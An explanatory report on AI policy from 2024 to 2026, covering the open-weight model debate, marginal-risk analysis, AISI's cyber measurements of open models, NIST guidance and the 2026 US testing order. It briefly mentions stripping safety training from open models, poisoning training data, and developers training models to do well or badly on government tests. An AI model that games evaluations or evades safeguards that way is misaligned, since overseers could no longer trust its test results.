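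Opponents of open-weight models point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon spread over file-sharing networks. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that year that people could use highly capable open models for disinformation, email scams and attacks on critical infrastructure. The developer of a closed model can at least watch for misuse and cut off the user. Users of an open-weight model can also remove its safety training, and when Patel raised this, Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try.

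Zuckerberg said Meta would not release a model if there were "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg said it was hard to say in the abstract, but that it would depend on which bad behaviours Meta could not mitigate, rather than which ones the model showed. This standard is harder to meet for an open-weight model than for one on Meta's own servers, where the company can add a fix after release. But Zuckerberg named no test or capability that would settle the matter, so an outsider could not have told whether Meta was following the standard.

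Zuckerberg and Patel came closest to the central disagreement when they discussed defence. Zuckerberg drew on software security to argue that if good AI is everywhere, people will find and repair flaws everywhere, and an attacker with a weaker model will do worse against a system protected by a stronger one. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons didn't work like that. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure that everything worked like software. He said developers could leave some knowledge out of a model's training, and that this was an area to watch.

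The software argument is reasonable as long as defenders get the stronger model first and fix their systems before attackers catch up. It is much weaker for biology, because nobody can protect a million people overnight the way a company can patch a million computers.

### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were often talking past each other because they compared open models with different things. They proposed to measure *marginal risk*, the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. For any particular kind of misuse, an analyst has to answer six questions:

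1. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend against the added part?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

Under this test, the analyst has to show that a model helps an attacker more than the internet does, and that information was what the attacker lacked. Showing that the model gives accurate information about dangerous germs isn't enough. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which using a language model did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone.

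They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They said these six could not by themselves show an added risk, but that this did not make them wrong.

The paper applied the test to two cases, with different results. It judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same ones, and its authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. It reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and people had already suffered harm.

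Meta had applied similar reasoning to Llama 3. Its model card describes a test in which outside experts compared the model's help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons to what a person could achieve through web search. The card doesn't give the result.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't catch dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. Another difficulty is that once a strong open model is available, the next one adds little risk by comparison, so every release in a series could pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. The framework allows an analyst to avoid this by also comparing each open release with offering the same model only through the developer's own servers.

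### The US government decides to monitor

Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, took on the work and opened a public consultation in February 2024. It asked about the risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models, and whether government should support or restrict open weights. Comments were due by 27 March, according to the law firm Cooley (2024), three weeks before Meta released Llama 3.

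NTIA received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three options: restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose to monitor and advised against restrictions "at this time", but wanted the government to keep the option of imposing them later.

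NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) based its reasoning on marginal risk. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, through research and if necessary compulsory audits, and evaluate it against thresholds set in advance. The government could then restrict access to models if the risks grew. Among other things, NTIA wanted officials to measure how long it takes for abilities in the best closed models to appear in open ones.

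Supporters of openness were pleased. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) welcomed NTIA's attention to the benefits of open models for competition, research and public safety. But NTIA itself identified the weak point in its monitoring plan. Evidence of a serious risk might arrive only after a developer had built or released the dangerous model. A government can still act at that stage if the model is closed, but it may be too late if the weights are open. Monitoring therefore works only if open models stay far enough behind closed ones that risks appear in closed models first.

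### How far behind are open models?

Two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that delay for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find which closed models had performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it has fewer such simulations.

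The open models were also cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, at the developers' advertised prices.

The simulated networks had no people defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't mean that an open model could break into a well-run bank. They also don't show that the gap will stay this small. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and neither open model had matched those jumps. AISI warned against applying the figures to other fields, though its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months.

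The finding gives some support to both sides of the 2024 argument. Closed models still lead, so defenders can use them to find and fix flaws first, as Zuckerberg had hoped. But they have only months to do it, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for software flaws, but said the assessment would need to change as models improved. Their result cannot be assumed to hold for models that can carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.

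The lead in open weights has also moved to China. AISI had picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as likely leaders among open models and planned to test Kimi K3 next. All three come from Chinese developers. In 2024, an American restriction on weights would have covered Meta, one of the world's most important open developers, but by July 2026 it would not have covered the strongest open models. That weakens the case for one country acting alone, but it does not make the models less dangerous.

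### Does Meta still release its best models?

Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, 2025). On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it closed. Bloomberg called this a pivot from the earlier strategy (*Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026). Zuckerberg said at the time that open models would follow (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

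On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, under what it called a permissive licence. Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes its main warning as the danger of a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence, much as he had argued in 2024. He also wanted the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

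In the essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But Meta's own April 2024 licence for Llama 3 had forbidden people to train rival models on Llama's output. Meta relaxed this ban three months later.

He also promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In 2024 he had said Meta would decide on releases case by case.

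On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the company's most capable models, and offered them through its own online services. Three days later it released the weights of an earlier, less capable model as Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated this as a return to openness, but Meta had not released the weights of its best models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares the model only with other US open-weight models, and the licence again has commercial restrictions. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model had met the company's thresholds for release. The full evaluation report was to come after the weights were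 released.

Muse Spark Open also shows that a compute threshold can be a poor measure of a model's size. It has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and fits on two desktop computers. It uses only 42 billion of those parameters for any one token. By the same rule of thumb, counting only the parameters in use, Meta could have trained it on almost 40 trillion tokens before reaching the EU's 10^25 threshold.

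## What did the US executive order produce by its 180-day deadline?

The deadline fell on Saturday, 27 April 2024. The following Monday, the White House announced that agencies had finished every 180-day task on schedule, which slightly overstated their progress. Biden had told the Pentagon to complete a trial of AI for finding flaws in military software, but the White House said only that the Pentagon had "made progress on a pilot".

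Most of the results were guidance. The Labor Department advised federal contractors on their legal obligations when they use AI in employment decisions. The housing department confirmed that anti-discrimination law still applies to landlords who screen tenants with software. Homeland Security drew on nine agencies' risk assessments to write safety guidelines for companies that run critical infrastructure. The guidelines covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of AI systems.

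The framework for screening synthetic DNA had more force. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could order part of a dangerous virus that way. Under the framework, suppliers check the order and the customer. The White House could not compel them to do this by executive order. Instead, starting 180 days later, agencies would require the researchers they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen. Laboratories without federal funding could still buy from any supplier. In May 2025, Trump told his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

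The health department also announced a binding rule, which took effect later. It requires the health programmes it covers to look for and reduce discrimination in software that supports decisions about patients.

### The Homeland Security board

On 26 April, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named the 22 members of an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. They were to advise him on using AI safely in the sixteen sectors the US government counts as critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport, finance and food, and on preparing those sectors for attacks or breakdowns that involve AI. The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* noted that Mayorkas gave few details of what the department was already doing.

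The board's legal basis was Biden's order and the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which lets the secretary set up advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) describes the board's duties as "solely advisory". Members served two-year terms, but the secretary could dismiss them at any time. Mayorkas chaired the board but had no vote.

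The membership list in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) breaks down as follows:

| Type of member | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Adobe, Cisco |
| Heads of other companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
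| Public officials | 3 | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, the White House science adviser |
| Heads of civil rights and civil liberties groups | 3 | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Researchers and AI testers | 3 | Stanford University, the Brookings Institution, Humane Intelligence |

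Thirteen of the 22 board members ran companies, and SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* noted that corporate executives dominated. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, saw a "large conflict of interest" in taking advice from companies that sell closed models. He argued in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that these companies had a commercial reason to recommend against open models and present the recommendation as a safety measure.

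Mayorkas had already defended his choice, saying that it was "very important to bring key developers" onto the board, which would work on practical solutions and not theory (Shepardson, 2024, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*). That is a good reason to include some developers, but it doesn't explain why company heads needed a majority.

The board's rules made the objection harder to answer. The department appointed every member as a representative, meaning someone who openly speaks for an interest, rather than as a special government employee. Federal conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover representatives, so it did not require executives to sit out discussions that affected their own companies. Mayorkas also exempted the board, citing the sensitive subject, from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires committees to announce their meetings,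 open them to the public and release their papers.

Mayorkas told reporters that he had deliberately left out "social media companies", according to DailyAI. That would explain the absence of Meta and X, but Alphabet owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and the heads of both companies had seats. DailyAI asked whether Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's open-model strategies had played a part, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Some companies represented on the board also had an interest in open models: IBM had founded an alliance for open AI with Meta in December 2023, and Google had released the weights of its small Gemma models in February 2024. The NTIA, rather than the board, ran the government's main review of open weights, and it decided against restrictions.

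The board first met in early May. Mayorkas said afterwards that members saw civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*.

Its main product was a framework of roles and responsibilities, which the department published on 14 November 2024. It divides the work of keeping AI safe in infrastructure among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, for example, cloud providers should watch for suspicious activity, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and operators should tell the public how they use AI. This could help a power company that might otherwise assume the developer of its AI system has dealt with every risk. But the framework is voluntary, and it came out nine days after Trump won the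 presidential election.

On 20 January 2025, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* lists the AI board, then less than nine months old, among the bodies affected. In a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss everyone without replacements ready.

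### Four drafts from NIST

On 29 April, NIST published four draft documents totalling more than 200 pages and accepted comments on them until 2 June (NIST, 2024). The one that has lasted longest is the *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The other three dealt with narrower problems.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A) extended NIST's existing advice on secure code to training data. An attacker can *poison* a model by slipping doctored examples into its training data, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its code. NIST advised developers to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, tampering and bias, among other problems. It marked each task as low, medium or high priority.

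*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4) compared ways of showing where an image, recording or text came from. A developer can put a watermark in the content or attach a record of its origin as metadata. The draft also covered ways to prevent sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. Developers can filter such images out of the training data, and platforms can use digital fingerprints to recognise known images.

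*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5) sorted subjects by how ready they were for international standards. NIST thought that methods for tracing the origin of content and shared practices for testing AI systems were ready, but that other subjects needed more research first. Miller (2024) reports in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order* that NIST warned that standards could do harm if they "get ahead of the underpinning science".

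NIST also launched an evaluation programme called NIST GenAI. The Department of Commerce described it as a series of challenges intended partly to help people tell whether a human or an AI had produced something. In the pilot, some teams submitted systems that generate content and others submitted systems that try to detect it. NIST can therefore test detectors against new generators, which matters because a detector that does well on one model's output can do badly on another's.

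### How the generative AI profile works

One of the risks in the profile is *confabulation*, better known as hallucination. The final version of the profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also includes answers that contradict the prompt or the system's own earlier statements. NIST noted the objection that the word "hallucination" treats software as if it had a human mind.

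Language models can produce false statements because they predict the next word from patterns in their training data, and the likeliest words may not be true. NIST gives the example of a system that summarises patients' records, where a false summary could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The risk grows if the system also produces made-up reasons or citations that make the summary look sound.

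The profile then connects the risk to the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One item under "measure" is to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable. A suggested action for that item is to verify the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and during use. A hospital could do this by checking each statement in a sample of summaries against the patient's record. Under "manage", it would use the results to decide whether to go ahead.

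NIST does not set a maximum error rate. A profile depends on the user's goals, resources and tolerance for risk, so two hospitals could follow the same advice, find the same number of errors and make opposite decisions.

### What changed in the final version

The Commerce Department announced in a press release that the April draft contained 13 risks and more than 400 actions, but the 13 was probably a mistake. The National Law Review and the law firm Hunton, in *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, both counted 12. Miller wrote that there were ten, but two entries in her list each combine two risks, which makes 12.

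The final version, published on 26 July 2024, also lists 12 risks, but NIST regrouped some of their contents. The draft grouped toxic content with bias. The final version puts hateful content with dangerous and violent content, and leaves bias with *homogenisation*, the tendency of AI systems to produce output that is too uniform.

The list of actions shrank by about half. LatticeFlow AI's *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile* puts the final number at more than 200. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* attributes the revisions to public input. NIST's introduction also credits public comments, but gives no reason for the cut. NIST may have shortened the list because few organisations could work through 400 actions.

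The introduction explains that the suggested actions mostly concern governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident reporting because NIST's public working group had concentrated on those four subjects. It also explains that NIST left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems and kept to risks for which it had evidence. As a result, the 12 risks do not include an AI system escaping human control, although Biden's order had named that danger in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

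NIST finished the secure development guide and the standards plan on the same day as the profile. It published the final report on synthetic content in November.

### Did voluntary guidance matter?

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the drafts were a step in the right direction. She told Miller that they were "laying more bricks in the wall" by giving people shared concepts and vocabulary, and were not meant to solve the problems. She especially liked the standards plan, because people had long called for AI standards without saying what they wanted to standardise. She also pointed out that NIST was short of money and staff, and called its work under a six-month deadline "really quite heroic".

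The weakness of this approach is that companies can ignore all of it. NIST acknowledged in the standards plan that standards generally work only if organisations choose to adopt them, and that organisations will adopt only those they find useful. Careless companies therefore have no new reason to change, though careful ones may gain a better checklist.

Voluntary guidance can still gain legal weight when others adopt it. The National Law Review noted that earlier NIST frameworks had shaped industry standards. Under a Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially follows the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

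### After the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other orders and actions. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Developers no longer had to report large training runs. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced the rules for the government's own use of AI but kept some safeguards, including testing before use, for AI that seriously affects people.

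The revocation did not withdraw NIST's guidance. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It did not name the generative AI profile, but three of the profile's 12 risks (information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias) cover much the same subjects. NIST still offered the July 2024 profile, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), on its website in December 2025.

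NIST also kept writing guidance of the same kind. That month, it published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Work on security was less at risk under the new administration's policy than work on bias or misinformation.

### The 2026 order and its unpublished framework

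Trump returned to the testing of advanced models on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process in which the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run infrastructure, which the developer and the government choose together.

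| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if they are developing a covered model | No |
| Which models? | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Which dangers? | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
| What does the government receive? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |

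Trump's order is weaker than Biden's because developers can decline to take part, but the government gets more from those who do, since officials can run their own tests instead of reading a company's account of its tests. A threshold based on ability doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, but this one is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model crosses it.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft (The Next Web, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was not classified, but the White House chose not to publish it. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with leading companies, which agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, *Washington is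 keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Companies without an invitation could not see the contents (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access addresses a gap in many earlier proposals, since a company can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it.

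The framework excludes open-weight models. Nolan pointed out that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some developers of open models worried that customers would prefer closed models because they seemed to have government approval.

Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong, but many objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public could not judge the tests or the results.

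Thierer's charge is hard to reconcile with the text of the order, which rules out any mandatory licence. But the government can pressure developers in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer aware of this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. The report also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

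There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published list of cyber tasks would show attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons don't justify hiding the rules on who takes part and how. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centres with security clearance check them, because the NSA currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

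The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.
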